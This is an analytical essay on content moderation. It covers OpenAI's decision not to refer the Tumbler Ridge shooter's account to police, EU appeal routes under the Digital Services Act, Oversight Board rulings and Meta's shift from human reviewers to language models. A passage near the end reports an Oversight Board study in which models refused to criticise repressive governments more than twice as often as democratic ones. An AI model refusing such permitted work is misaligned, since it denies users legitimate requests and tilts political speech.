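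According to a letter from OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) to Canada's AI minister, after the software flagged the account, human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because staff saw no "credible and imminent planning". CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page critical of OpenAI by the law firm Edelson.

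If the Journal is right, software noticed this account and several people with authority discussed it, which did not happen with the fake Ronaldo video. The case did not go to the police because it did not meet the referral threshold, and more reviewers applying that threshold might well have reached the same result.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Jud Hoffman's team at Facebook once used nearly the same details to recognise credible threats. A rule based on these details is easy to apply, but a person planning violence has no reason to mention all of them to a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and O'Leary said OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today.

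According to the letter, the work with experts took place "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before the shooting. If it did, rechecking accounts it had already banned for violence might have brought this one back to its attention. A company has a much stronger reason to reopen old decisions when it changes a rule about threats to life than when it changes a rule about posts, where leaving them alone usually carries little danger.

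The user returned with a second account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned people who return, but it found the account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave the information to the police. DW reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police in June, and that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

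The case for referral was less obvious at the time than it is in hindsight, because the reviewers had to judge this account among others whose owners would never hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent conversations, and two of the users will go on to attack someone. A strict test might refer 20 accounts and catch one attacker. A looser test might refer 500 and catch both, but the company would also report to the police 479 more people who would have harmed nobody. Many people would accept this if a referral led to a quiet conversation with a local officer, but fewer would if it led to an armed raid.

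O'Leary's letter doesn't say how many accounts OpenAI reviews or refers, so outsiders can't estimate the downsides of the looser test. She promised to keep working on the criteria with the Canadian government, to set up direct contacts with the country's police and to reassess the automated systems' thresholds periodically. OpenAI could also ask the police what became of its referrals. A company that decides not to refer a dangerous user may learn of the mistake only from the news, without the kind of complaint that can alert a platform to a wrongly removed post.

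## Hearing appeals and answering to outside bodies

A user whose post is removed usually knows more about it than the reviewer did. If the user appeals, someone reviews the post again, and the platform restores it if the decision changes. The policy team can also learn from appeals. If many people win appeals under the same clause, reviewers or software are probably misapplying it. If many people lose appeals over the same kind of post, they may be objecting to the rule itself.

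Users in the EU have up to three places to appeal. The first is the platform, since Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to hear complaints. Users of Meta's platforms can then try the Oversight Board. Article 21 of the Act also lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the courts, such as Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Most of the figures below come from Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU in the first half of 2025, and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026.

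| | Platform's own appeal | Oversight Board | Out-of-court body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | people whose posts or accounts the platform restricts, and people whose reports it rejects | users who have exhausted Meta's appeals, and Meta itself | people and organisations in the EU |
| Who decides | the platform | outside experts | outside experts |
| Does it bind the platform? | it is the platform's own decision | yes, for the post | no |
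| Time | median of 0.9 hours at Meta | four and a half months in a recent case | average of 65 days at Appeals Centre Europe |
| Who pays | the platform | Meta, through a trust | free for users at Appeals Centre Europe |

### When the platform reviews itself

Facebook removed 23.8 million items from ordinary users in the EU in those six months. Users appealed about 2.25 million of the removals, and Facebook restored 786,000 items, or 35% of those appealed and 3.3% of those removed. People who had reported something and wanted Facebook to look again filed 1.94 million appeals, and Facebook removed the item in only 10% of them.

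The results also depend heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Share of removals by software | Share of removals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 4% | 27% |
| Adult nudity | 94% | 14% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% |
| Bullying | 15% | 23% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18% | 16% |

People contest removals for hate and bullying more often than removals for nudity, but they win far less often. Software makes nearly all the nudity removals, and a second look may quickly show that a removed picture is of a statue. With hateful conduct, a second reviewer applies the same guidelines as the first and will often read them the same way. An internal appeal can correct a misapplied rule but can do little to change the rule itself. Meta's guidance required leaving up the German post about "gang rape specialists", so an internal appeal to have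 it removed should have failed.

A median of 0.9 hours is fast. The Act requires qualified staff to supervise these decisions and bars platforms from relying on software alone. Reviewers often have less than a minute per post, so an hour is enough time for a person to look at an appeal, but Meta does not report how many appeals a person read.

Other platforms also reverse many of their decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through internal systems since the Act took effect, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard counts 45.3 million complaints decided in the second half of 2025, and platforms at least partly reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of these cases. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most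 of that total, so a change at one of them could alter it substantially.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

People choose which decisions to appeal, and platforms choose which appeals to fight, so a one-third success rate among appeals doesn't mean that platforms get a third of all their decisions wrong. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 900 of the removals are wrong, an error rate of 9%.

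| | Appeals against wrong removals | Appeals against correct removals | Posts restored | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing takes effort | 450 | 450 | 450 | 50% |
| Appealing takes one tap | 600 | 1,800 | 600 | 25% |
| Appealing takes effort, and the platform concedes 150 cases it should have won | 450 | 450 | 600 | 67% |

The error rate is 9% in every row. The overturn rate in the second row is half that in the first, although the platform corrects more of its mistakes. In the third row, the platform concedes some appeals because keeping a mildly offensive post offline isn't worth the effort of a careful review. A regulator who rewarded low overturn rates would encourage platforms to reject good appeals.

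Meta also cautions about its own figures that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". It reported later reversing 6.0% of automatic removals on Facebook in Romanian and 23.1% in Italian. The software may be much worse at Italian, Italian speakers may appeal more, or the people who review Italian appeals may be more generous. Meta could find out by estimating what share of automatic removals in each language were correct.

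Comparing restorations with estimated errors gives a rough idea of how many mistakes appeals miss. If 9% of Facebook's European removals in those six months were wrong, as Meta's later worldwide precision figure would suggest, that is about 2.1 million mistakes, and the 786,000 restorations corrected at most 37% of them.

### Taking a platform to an out-of-court body

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about half of them within its remit. It checks whether a platform followed its own policies, including any human rights standards the platform applies to them. By the end of March it had made about 10,300 decisions. It read the content in 2,907 of these cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of those, an overturn rate of 59%.

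The remaining 7,378 were default decisions. If a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user without seeing it. Counting default decisions as wins for users would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but the increase would only reflect how often platforms failed to send the content.

Most defaults concern banned accounts. The centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes over bans but received the content in fewer than 150, and it overturned the ban in 35% of those. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, and sometimes argued that Article 21 doesn't cover bans for repeated violations. A user who wins by default gets a ruling that contains no reasoning about the ban and that the platform may ignore. Many users have written to the centre in frustration.

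Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to obey them. Meta received 491 out-of-court decisions about Facebook in the first half of 2025, and 295 went against it. It reports implementing 32%, without making clear whether that is 32% of all the decisions or only of those that went against it, so it implemented between about 94 and 157 of the 295. Of more than 1,000 decisions on hate speech disputes from three civil society groups, the centre knows of only a handful that platforms implemented.

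Some of the ignored cases were clear-cut. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, a non-profit organisation disputed hundreds of racist Instagram posts, many comparing Black players to monkeys, which Meta's rules expressly forbid. The centre had reviewed 20 of the posts and ruled against Meta every time, yet several were still online when it published its report.

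Across all platforms, the centre disagreed with 70% of the decisions it could review that left reported hate speech up. Like the internal figures, this is not an error rate, because many of the disputes came from experienced organisations that know the rules and choose which cases to bring. The Slovak group digiQ, for example, won 84% of its reviewed disputes. But on bullying and misinformation, the centre agreed with most decisions to leave posts up.

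The Act allows out-of-court bodies to charge users no more than a nominal fee, and platforms pay the fees when they lose, though Maynard calls this route a paid one. Users can choose among the certified bodies, so a body could attract business by favoring users. Appeals Centre Europe sided with platforms in 41% of the cases it reviewed, which is some evidence that it doesn't do this.

Civil society groups also use their disputes to show where enforcement fails. digiQ's cases mostly concerned Slovak hate speech that the platforms' software had missed or that nobody had assessed. In March 2026 the centre passed examples from digiQ and two other groups to the European Commission and national regulators for a report on systemic risks. Sharing these examples may do more good than the individual rulings, because regulators can act on a pattern even when the platform ignores each decision.

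### What the Oversight Board's rulings settle

The Oversight Board has more power over a single post, because Meta must carry out its decision unless doing so could break the law. But the Board chooses its cases, and it prefers those that could affect many users, matter greatly to public discourse or raise important questions about Meta's policies (Oversight Board, *Public Comments Portal*, 2026).

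The Oversight Board hears very few cases. It restarts its case numbering each year, and a recent ruling on a sexualised AI video is number 21 for 2026. Facebook turned down about 3.2 million appeals in six months in the EU alone. If the Board decided 100 cases a year, all from that group, it would hear about one in 64,000 at that rate. The Board is negligible as a way of correcting mistakes for users, so its main value has to come from what Meta does with similar posts.

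The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* distinguishes standard decisions, which include recommendations, from expedited decisions for emergencies and summary decisions for cases in which Meta reverses its decision after the Board picks the post. These reversals suggest that Meta's earlier reviews were hasty. A user whose post the Board doesn't pick may have just as good a case but has no way to make Meta review it as closely.

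The Board uses its earlier rulings much like precedent, citing them, for instance, when it separates real threats from political rhetoric. But Meta decides how far a ruling extends beyond the post, whereas a court's precedent binds lower courts. In 2023 the Board recommended suspending the accounts of Cambodia's former prime minister, Hun Sen, over his threats of violence, but Meta refused. Golda Benjamin of the digital rights group Access Now, quoted in Scoop's *Cambodia*, said the refusal sent "a dangerous signal" that Meta would tolerate such speech.

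Split decisions weaken the Board's precedents further. After the Board split over the German post, for instance, Meta could reject the majority's recommendation for much the same reasons the minority had given. A unanimous Board might not have persuaded Meta either. But publishing the split is more honest than hiding it, and it gives the policy team the best arguments on each side.

### What "implement or explore" leaves open

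Meta had answered 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, and says it has committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it can. On its home page, the Oversight Board (2024) gives an apparently older figure of 60% of more than 250 recommendations "implemented or in progress". MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta implemented about 75% of more than 300.

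These counts cover different periods, but what they count matters more. A company can explore an idea for two years and then reject it, and Meta's 80% includes both recommendations it has carried out and ones it is still assessing, such as letting ordinary reviewers remove fake celebrity endorsements.

In an appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta lists 21 of 89 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term and 2 as having no further updates. The Board often attaches a test to a recommendation, and Meta may mark the recommendation complete without meeting that test. After Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers had used to study its platforms, the Board asked it to give former users quick access to the replacement. The test was a list showing that at least 75% of them got access within three weeks. Meta declined to share the list for privacy reasons,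 launched a new application portal and marked the recommendation complete.

For another recommendation, the Board wanted a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said they could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. Meta cited its continuing improvements and its public log of changes, and marked that recommendation complete too. Meta openly describes its commitment in both cases as "implementing in part", but the 80% figure includes them without that qualification. A more useful count would include only the recommendations that passed the Board's own test.

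Some of the Oversight Board's recommendations have changed how Meta treats users. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta now gives people more specific notices when it removes posts after formal government reports. Over one year, the rate at which it notified users rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. Users who know that a government asked for a removal can write a better appeal, even if they have never heard of the Board.

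### The first ruling on a banned account

Since 2020, users have complained to Board members about lost accounts, but the Board has no authority to hear their appeals. It took its first such case in January 2026 because Meta referred one, and published its ruling on 4 June.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta's systems didn't send either threat to a reviewer quickly. The journalist complained to people she knew at Meta, who escalated the case twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed only a post that called her a whore. After the second, it found the threats and permanently disabled the account.

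Meta ordinarily bans an account permanently after it collects enough strikes for violations. Strikes expire after a year, and the account loses features before it is banned. A single violation can also lead to a permanent ban if it is serious enough. This user was close to the strike limit but had not reached it, so Meta based the ban on the danger to the journalist.

The Board agreed with the ban but criticised much of the system behind it. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live. Instagram has no temporary suspension between these restrictions and a permanent ban. Meta stated on one public page that a 30-day ban on creating content could follow five strikes, and on another that it could follow ten. For the most serious cases, staff consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity".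 The Board thought these factors so broad that two reviewers could reach different results without good reason, and it asked for a more detailed framework that still leaves room for judgment.

More than 750 people sent comments that met the Board's terms. Many said that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation material they had never posted, and some said it had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board responded with principles for the whole industry. It said platforms should let banned users see the reasons for the decision and respond in writing, and should prioritize human review in borderline cases. An appeal is not effective if it goes through "the same automated process" with the same information. The Board also wants platforms to publish how many accounts they ban under each route and how many bans follow a government request.

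These are sensible principles, and the first would take little effort to adopt. *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, by Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, also describes users who feel powerless against unexplained decisions. But the case was a poor test of the problem most commenters described. Meta picked an account whose user had plainly threatened someone, and the Board heard from the journalist but not from the banned user. The ruling was a pilot without formal recommendations, so Meta has nothing specific to accept or decline. Someone wrongly flagged by software for sharing child abuse material still can't appeal to the Board.

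### Discipline or cover

Supporters of outside review can point out that when the Board selects a post, Meta's specialists have to judge it and give reasons that outsiders can criticize. The Board's questions have also made some internal guidance public, such as the default on quantifiers. Expecting such questions gives Meta some reason to write rules it can defend.

On a sceptical view, Meta gains respectability from a body that leaves nearly all its decisions untouched. Turner calls the Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight", which is valuable praise for a company facing regulators. Meta also influences what the Board sees through referrals, and it decides which recommendations to adopt.

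Meta also funds the Board. Reuters reported in May 2026 that Meta had added $13 million to fund the Board through 2028, after committing in 2024 to at least $30 million a year. According to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts and told members that it might stop paying after 2028. Platformer's sources also said that referrals had slowed. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, says that the money goes into an irrevocable trust and that Meta has promised to keep referring difficult cases. The trust stops Meta from taking back what it has paid, but it doesn't oblige the company to pay more. The Board's harsh rulings on deepfakes in September 2026 show little sign of timidity, but it can take fewer cases as its budget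 shrinks.

The sceptics are right about individual posts, and the supporters have a better case on explanations and procedures. Meta could measure whether rulings change how it treats similar posts. It could take a few hundred comparable posts from before and after each ruling and publish how often its decisions matched the Board's reasoning. For the account-ban case, the comparison should include how quickly Meta reviews threats against journalists who have no contacts at the company.

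## Replacing reviewers with language models

Large platforms now use large language models to make many of the decisions that human reviewers used to make. They also use the models for some appeals, which can correct a decision that a classifier or a reviewer has already made.

### How a model applies a written policy

The platform gives the model the policy, the post and a question, such as which of the listed rules the post breaks, if any. The model estimates how probable each answer is as a continuation of this input, and the platform usually uses the most likely one. The platform can also ask for a short reason and the clause that supports it. Because the model has learned from a large body of text how people use words like "threat" and "satire", it can make a reasonable attempt at applying a rule that wasn't in its training data.

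A classifier learns a rule from labeled examples, so when the rule changes, engineers have to relabel the examples and retrain it. With a language model that follows a written policy, the policy team could edit a sentence instead. For instance, to reverse Meta's default on attacks that lack a quantifier, the team would replace one instruction. The model could then apply the new instruction to the next post and recheck old posts the same afternoon.

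Models need detailed instructions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models varying amounts of the policy of Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. With only the names and descriptions of the labels, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging. Bluesky's policy, as the researchers assembled it, runs to about 3,000 words, and Meta's public policy to more than 26,000. A model can reread all of that for every post, which no person can do in nineteen seconds.

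Editing a policy's text helps only if the model follows it. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to spot unsafe requests and answers in chatbot conversations, comes with its own list of harms. When Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy instead, its F1 score on randomly chosen posts rose from 0.14 to 0.24. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44. The study doesn't show how models respond when a policy changes. A platform could test this by giving a model a rule, then the opposite rule, and counting how many decisions flip.

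Meta's system combines the two methods. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals. Some of those decisions presumably followed rules that Meta has since changed, so the models could keep applying the old rules, much as a classifier does.

Models could also reduce the amount of graphic material people see, but the reviewers who remain may each see more of it. Suppose 100 reviewers each judge 1,000 posts a day, 50 of them distressing. A model takes over 90% of all posts but only 60% of the distressing ones, because many of those are hard to judge, and the contractor keeps ten reviewers. The total number of distressing posts that people see falls from 5,000 a day to 2,000, but the number each remaining reviewer sees rises from 50 to 200.

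### Meta's announcement of March 2026

In May 2025, Meta said that it was relying more on AI to enforce its rules and that models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, according to WYSU (2025), an American public radio station. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years, once each had consistently outperformed existing methods. The rules would stay the same. Meta would rely less on outside vendors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

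In early tests, the systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. They caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. One system reduced views of adverts with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

These results are useful, but most of them concern questions of fact, such as whether a shop's website is fake or whether an account belongs to the footballer. None of the published tests covered hateful conduct, bullying or satire. Meta also said that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. That figure doesn't show how well the systems work in those languages.

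In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta said that people would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. It also said that its experts write the policies and design, train and evaluate the systems. The phrase "a key role" does not commit Meta to having a person make each of these decisions. By July, Constantin was reporting in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) that Meta's AI had deleted accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. Meta's statement and Constantin's report could both be accurate if software screens the appeals and people see only some of them.

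In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the Oversight Board's four co-chairs welcomed the plan, hoping for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and improvements in neglected languages. But they warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asked Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones.

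### Ninety per cent of what

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta had accelerated the plan. 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, attributes the news to four people with knowledge of it. They said that language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review that year, and that human review of some types of content might fall by more than 90% by the end of it. (The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of the change to 2025, which would make the pace much less abrupt.)

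The 90% figure refers to only part of the review work, but the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, soon turned it into a share of staff. The article itself describes tasks. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) refers to workload for specific formats, and heise refers to nine in ten tasks for certain types of content.

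The number of human reviews can fall faster than the number of reviewers needed, because models will probably take the easy posts first. Suppose 90 of every 100 posts take a reviewer ten seconds each and the other ten take a minute each. If a model takes all 90, the number of human reviews falls by 90%, but the hours fall by only 60%. Reviewers are still losing their jobs, starting with contractors whose contracts Meta doesn't renew. Meta's moderation staff for the EU had already shrunk by nearly a quarter.

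The Financial Times's sources expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year, which would help pay for its investment in AI. Meta disputes that cost is the reason. The estimate looks high. If Meta still had 15,000 reviewers and replaced them all, each would have to cost more than $130,000 a year for the company to save $2 billion. The estimate may include savings from reviewing adverts or other work.

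TikTok also cut several hundred jobs in Malaysia in October 2024, many of them in moderation, and put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk in August 2025. It said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using more AI, and that automated systems already made over 85% of its removals. The Communication Workers Union replied that the tools were immature.

TikTok's figure for the automated share of removals is a weak defence, because firing reviewers raises it. If software removes 85 posts and people remove 15, the automated share is 85%. If the company then fires two-thirds of the reviewers and the rest remove only five posts, the share rises to 94%, but ten more harmful posts stay up. The figure also doesn't measure whether the removals were right.

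### What Meta's employees described in November

In late November 2026 the Guardian published accounts from people inside Meta. According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), one employee called the change "really a mess" and had repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about a problem, only to learn that they no longer existed. Others described "skeleton teams". Harrison Dupré reports that some of these were down to two-thirds or half of their former size, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that layoffs cut some by half or two-thirds.

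The employees said the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also said it had become much harder to get a mistake corrected, even for people who know someone at Meta. This would be a large change, because personal contacts have often brought difficult cases to a specialist, as they did for the journalist with a bullseye over her face.

These sources are a few anonymous people at a company that was cutting jobs, and none of them could see the whole system. They probably know whether a team still exists, but they are less likely to know whether the overall error rate has gone up.

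bdnews24.com also cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. The count can rise because Meta takes down more accounts or because more people have heard of the group and report to it. It doesn't separate takedowns by language models from the rest, and the group's count is tiny next to the number of accounts Meta restricts. It is a good reason to investigate and a poor measure of the effect of AI.

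### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

Meta answered that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations. It denied enforcing its rules according to anyone's politics and pointed out that users can appeal.

Taken at face value, Meta's figures show a modest improvement. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are wrong. If the models made 13% fewer mistakes and caught 10% more real violations, they would make 87 wrong removals and 990 right ones, and the share of removals that are right would rise from 90% to about 92%. If Meta means that the share of wrong removals fell by 13%, from 10% to 8.7%, the models would make about 94 wrong removals, only 6% fewer than the reviewers.

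The same two percentages had already appeared in the June reports. Around that time, according to heise, Meta told employees to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. It is therefore unclear which model the figures describe. Either both models scored the same, or the "latest tests" are not very recent.

An outsider judging the claim would first need to know who decided what counts as a mistake. If Meta's auditors decided by applying its internal guidelines, the test measures how closely people and models follow those guidelines, and models trained on earlier human decisions may have an advantage in predicting the auditors' decisions. The outsider would also need to know which people the models outperformed. A contractor's reviewer with half a minute per post is easy to outperform. Doing so would still help users, but it would not justify dissolving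 a team of specialists.

Models can make fewer mistakes than people overall but more in smaller languages. For example, if people make 80 mistakes in widely spoken languages and 20 in smaller ones, and models make 57 and 30, the models make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the smaller languages. Meta's figures and its employees' complaints about languages other than English would then both be right.

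The results may depend most on which cases were tested. Spam and nudity could account for nearly all the improvement while moderation of satire and political insults got worse. Checking the claim that the models find more violations also requires labels for posts that neither the models nor the reviewers flagged, since both may have missed some violations. Meta could publish the results by rule and by language, and separately report those for posts on which its own labellers disagreed.

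The Oversight Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system to prepare guidance for the whole industry, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). In October it asked the public how companies should audit such systems and when a case should go to a person. The Board may be able to publish information about Meta's error rates, but how much will depend on the terms of its access.

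### Models on disputed Reddit comments

In their study of Reddit's public moderation logs, Alipour and colleagues tested six language models on 1,000 cases from each of 24 communities. Half of the cases were disputed, and equal numbers had ended in approval and removal. They gave each model the community's description, its rules and the comment, and asked whether moderators should approve or remove the comment. These are the scores of the best model, Llama 70B, on a version of F1 that averages over approvals and removals. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

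| Type of case | Score |
|---|---|
| People only, undisputed | 0.61 |
| Disputed, with a bot involved | 0.59 |
| People disagreed with each other | about 0.51 |
| Bot involved, undisputed | about 0.51 |

The best model scored barely above chance on comments that divided human moderators, but a perfect model might not have scored much higher. The study treats the last action in each case as correct, and if moderators split evenly over a comment, that action depends partly on who happened to review it last. A low score can mean that the model interprets comments poorly or that the text alone doesn't determine the final decision. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would need to show moderators from the same community the same comments without context and score their decisions the same way.

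The score of 0.61 on undisputed cases is also low, probably partly for the same reason. Many comments were in the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review, which a model can't tell from the text of one comment. Bots that search for words like "tren" are also hard to predict from a sensible reading of the rules. The models were also small or old by late 2026, and stronger ones should do better on cases that depend on slang or irony.

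In the disputed cases, Llama 70B matched the human decision more often when the comment's text was clear, the moderator was experienced, or the decision was a removal. The chance of a match also varied by community. It averaged about 53%, but ranged from about 46% in communities one standard deviation below the average to about 60% in those one standard deviation above. A platform that used one model for every community would serve some considerably worse than others.

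### The same policy, read by different models

Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models on 4,000 Bluesky posts with text and images. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled disagreements. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, they judged that 27 broke the policy. The best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own combination of software and moderators.

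That comparison flatters the models. Working back from the published rates gives roughly these counts for the random sample:

| | Harmful posts flagged, of 27 | Harmless posts flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 18 | 15 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 17 | 21 | 31 |
| Gemma 4 | 18 | 25 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 | 16 | 35 | 46 |
| Bluesky's system | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| Flagging nothing | 0 | 0 | 27 |

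Gemini missed fewer posts than the system it outperformed but raised more false alarms, so it made as many mistakes overall. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is, which F1 doesn't measure. The counts are also small enough that chance could have affected the result. The models did much better on 1,000 posts that resembled ones Bluesky had already labelled. Bluesky had left these posts alone, but the researchers thought 35% of them broke the policy. Gemini found 87% of those violations, and four in five of its flags were correct. These results suggest using models to choose posts for review before trusting them to decide alone.

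Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, which anyone can download, usually chose the same label when given the same 177 rules, but their disagreements followed a pattern. Qwen often labelled posts as pornography that Gemma placed in milder sexual categories, and it often left up posts that Gemma labelled as rude. Gemma labelled one crude post about Christ as intolerant towards Christians, while Qwen labelled it only as rude.

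Majumdar and colleagues then asked each model which parts of the policy supported its decision. When the two models chose the same label, they cited similar rules (the correlation between how often they cited each rule was 0.82). When they chose different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58. In the disputes over rudeness, Gemma tended to cite the definition of "rude", and Qwen the exceptions to it. Between them, the models cited only about three-fifths of the rules. The citations may not reflect how the models decide, but they show that the models can use the same policy to make plausible cases for different labels.

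Two of the researchers judged which model had been right, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.27). On posts that one model labeled rude and the other labeled safe, they agreed on the better decision 40% of the time. Meta's specialists and the Oversight Board had the same trouble agreeing about the Scottish councillor's video. A better model won't resolve these disagreements when the policy supports two interpretations.

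### Consistency, or one bias applied everywhere

A single model can give similar posts similar answers, which thousands of reviewers can't. The benefit is clearest where the policy team has settled the question. If Meta's guidance is to leave up attacks without a quantifier, a model that follows it will give users in Kraków and Cologne the same result. Inconsistency among reviewers is also a weaker reason for escalation-only rules when one model reads the posts, although the model may still lack facts that a specialist could look up.

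When the meaning of a rule is unsettled, a model's consistency can spread one mistake to almost every similar post. Suppose 1,000 people post similar jokes that a rule should protect, and 40% of reviewers misread the rule. Reviewers would remove about 400 of the jokes, while a single model would remove either almost none or almost all. The model still makes fewer mistakes on average if it usually applies rules as most reviewers would.

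These removals are also harder to undo. With human reviewers, an author who appeals gets a second reader and, in this example, a 60% chance of success. If the same model reviews the appeal with the same instructions, it will usually reach the same decision. The removals won't look like a mistake to people inside the platform either, because the decisions are all consistent.

Replacing reviewers with a single model can also eliminate minority readings. When people review cases, even in panels, a reading that only a fifth of them share still prevails occasionally. A single model may never apply that reading, or may apply it every time.

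Meta has already had a small version of this problem with much simpler software. One person's error put a cartoon in a database of banned images, and Meta's systems then removed copies wherever they appeared. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups*, but Meta left the cartoon in the database until the Oversight Board took up the case. A platform could automatically send a model's instructions to a person for review once enough appeals against the same kind of decision succeed.

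Checking one model against another is a partial safeguard, because models from different companies can share a bias, in which case their agreement is not independent confirmation. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) asked models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to criticise governments. The models refused more than twice as often for repressive regimes as for more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026). The study tested what models write rather than how they moderate, and a model that refuses to write a criticism of a president may still leave one up.

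A direct test for bias would change only the group or politician mentioned in real posts and check whether the decision changes when the rule gives no reason for it to. Human reviewers should take the same test, since they have biases too. Majumdar and colleagues did not examine whether the differences between their models disadvantage particular groups, which they list as future work.

These results also bear on Meta's switch from Gemini to Muse Spark. If two models apply the same policy differently, replacing one with the other changes what users may post, even if nobody edits the rules. Before such a switch, Meta could run both models on the same few thousand posts in each language and have the policy team decide the cases on which they differ.

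### Fewer human decisions to learn from

Platforms use reviewers' decisions to train moderation software and to check whether it is still accurate. When models take over most reviews, the platform loses much of this data. The remaining data is also more skewed, because people mainly see posts that a model classifies with low confidence and miss its high-confidence errors.

When language models replace reviewers, the models' error rates become hard to measure first in languages with few speakers, because there are fewer human decisions to check the models against. Suppose auditors use 1,000 reviewer decisions a month in one language to estimate a model's error rate, and the estimate is 10%. It is accurate to within about two percentage points. With 100 decisions, it is accurate only to within about six, so if the error rate rose to 15%, auditors could not be sure that it had changed.

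A platform can train a model on the model's own answers or another model's instead of reviewers' decisions, but any bias in those answers then passes to the next version, as in the system that Keswani and colleagues describe. New slang and events are also difficult to handle, because someone has to notice that a harmless word has become an insult before anyone can write an instruction about it.

When one language model replaces several reviewers, the policy team loses the split votes that can reveal an unclear rule, because the model gives only one answer. Running several models, or one model with several instructions, can recover some of that information, but models don't always disagree on the same cases as people.

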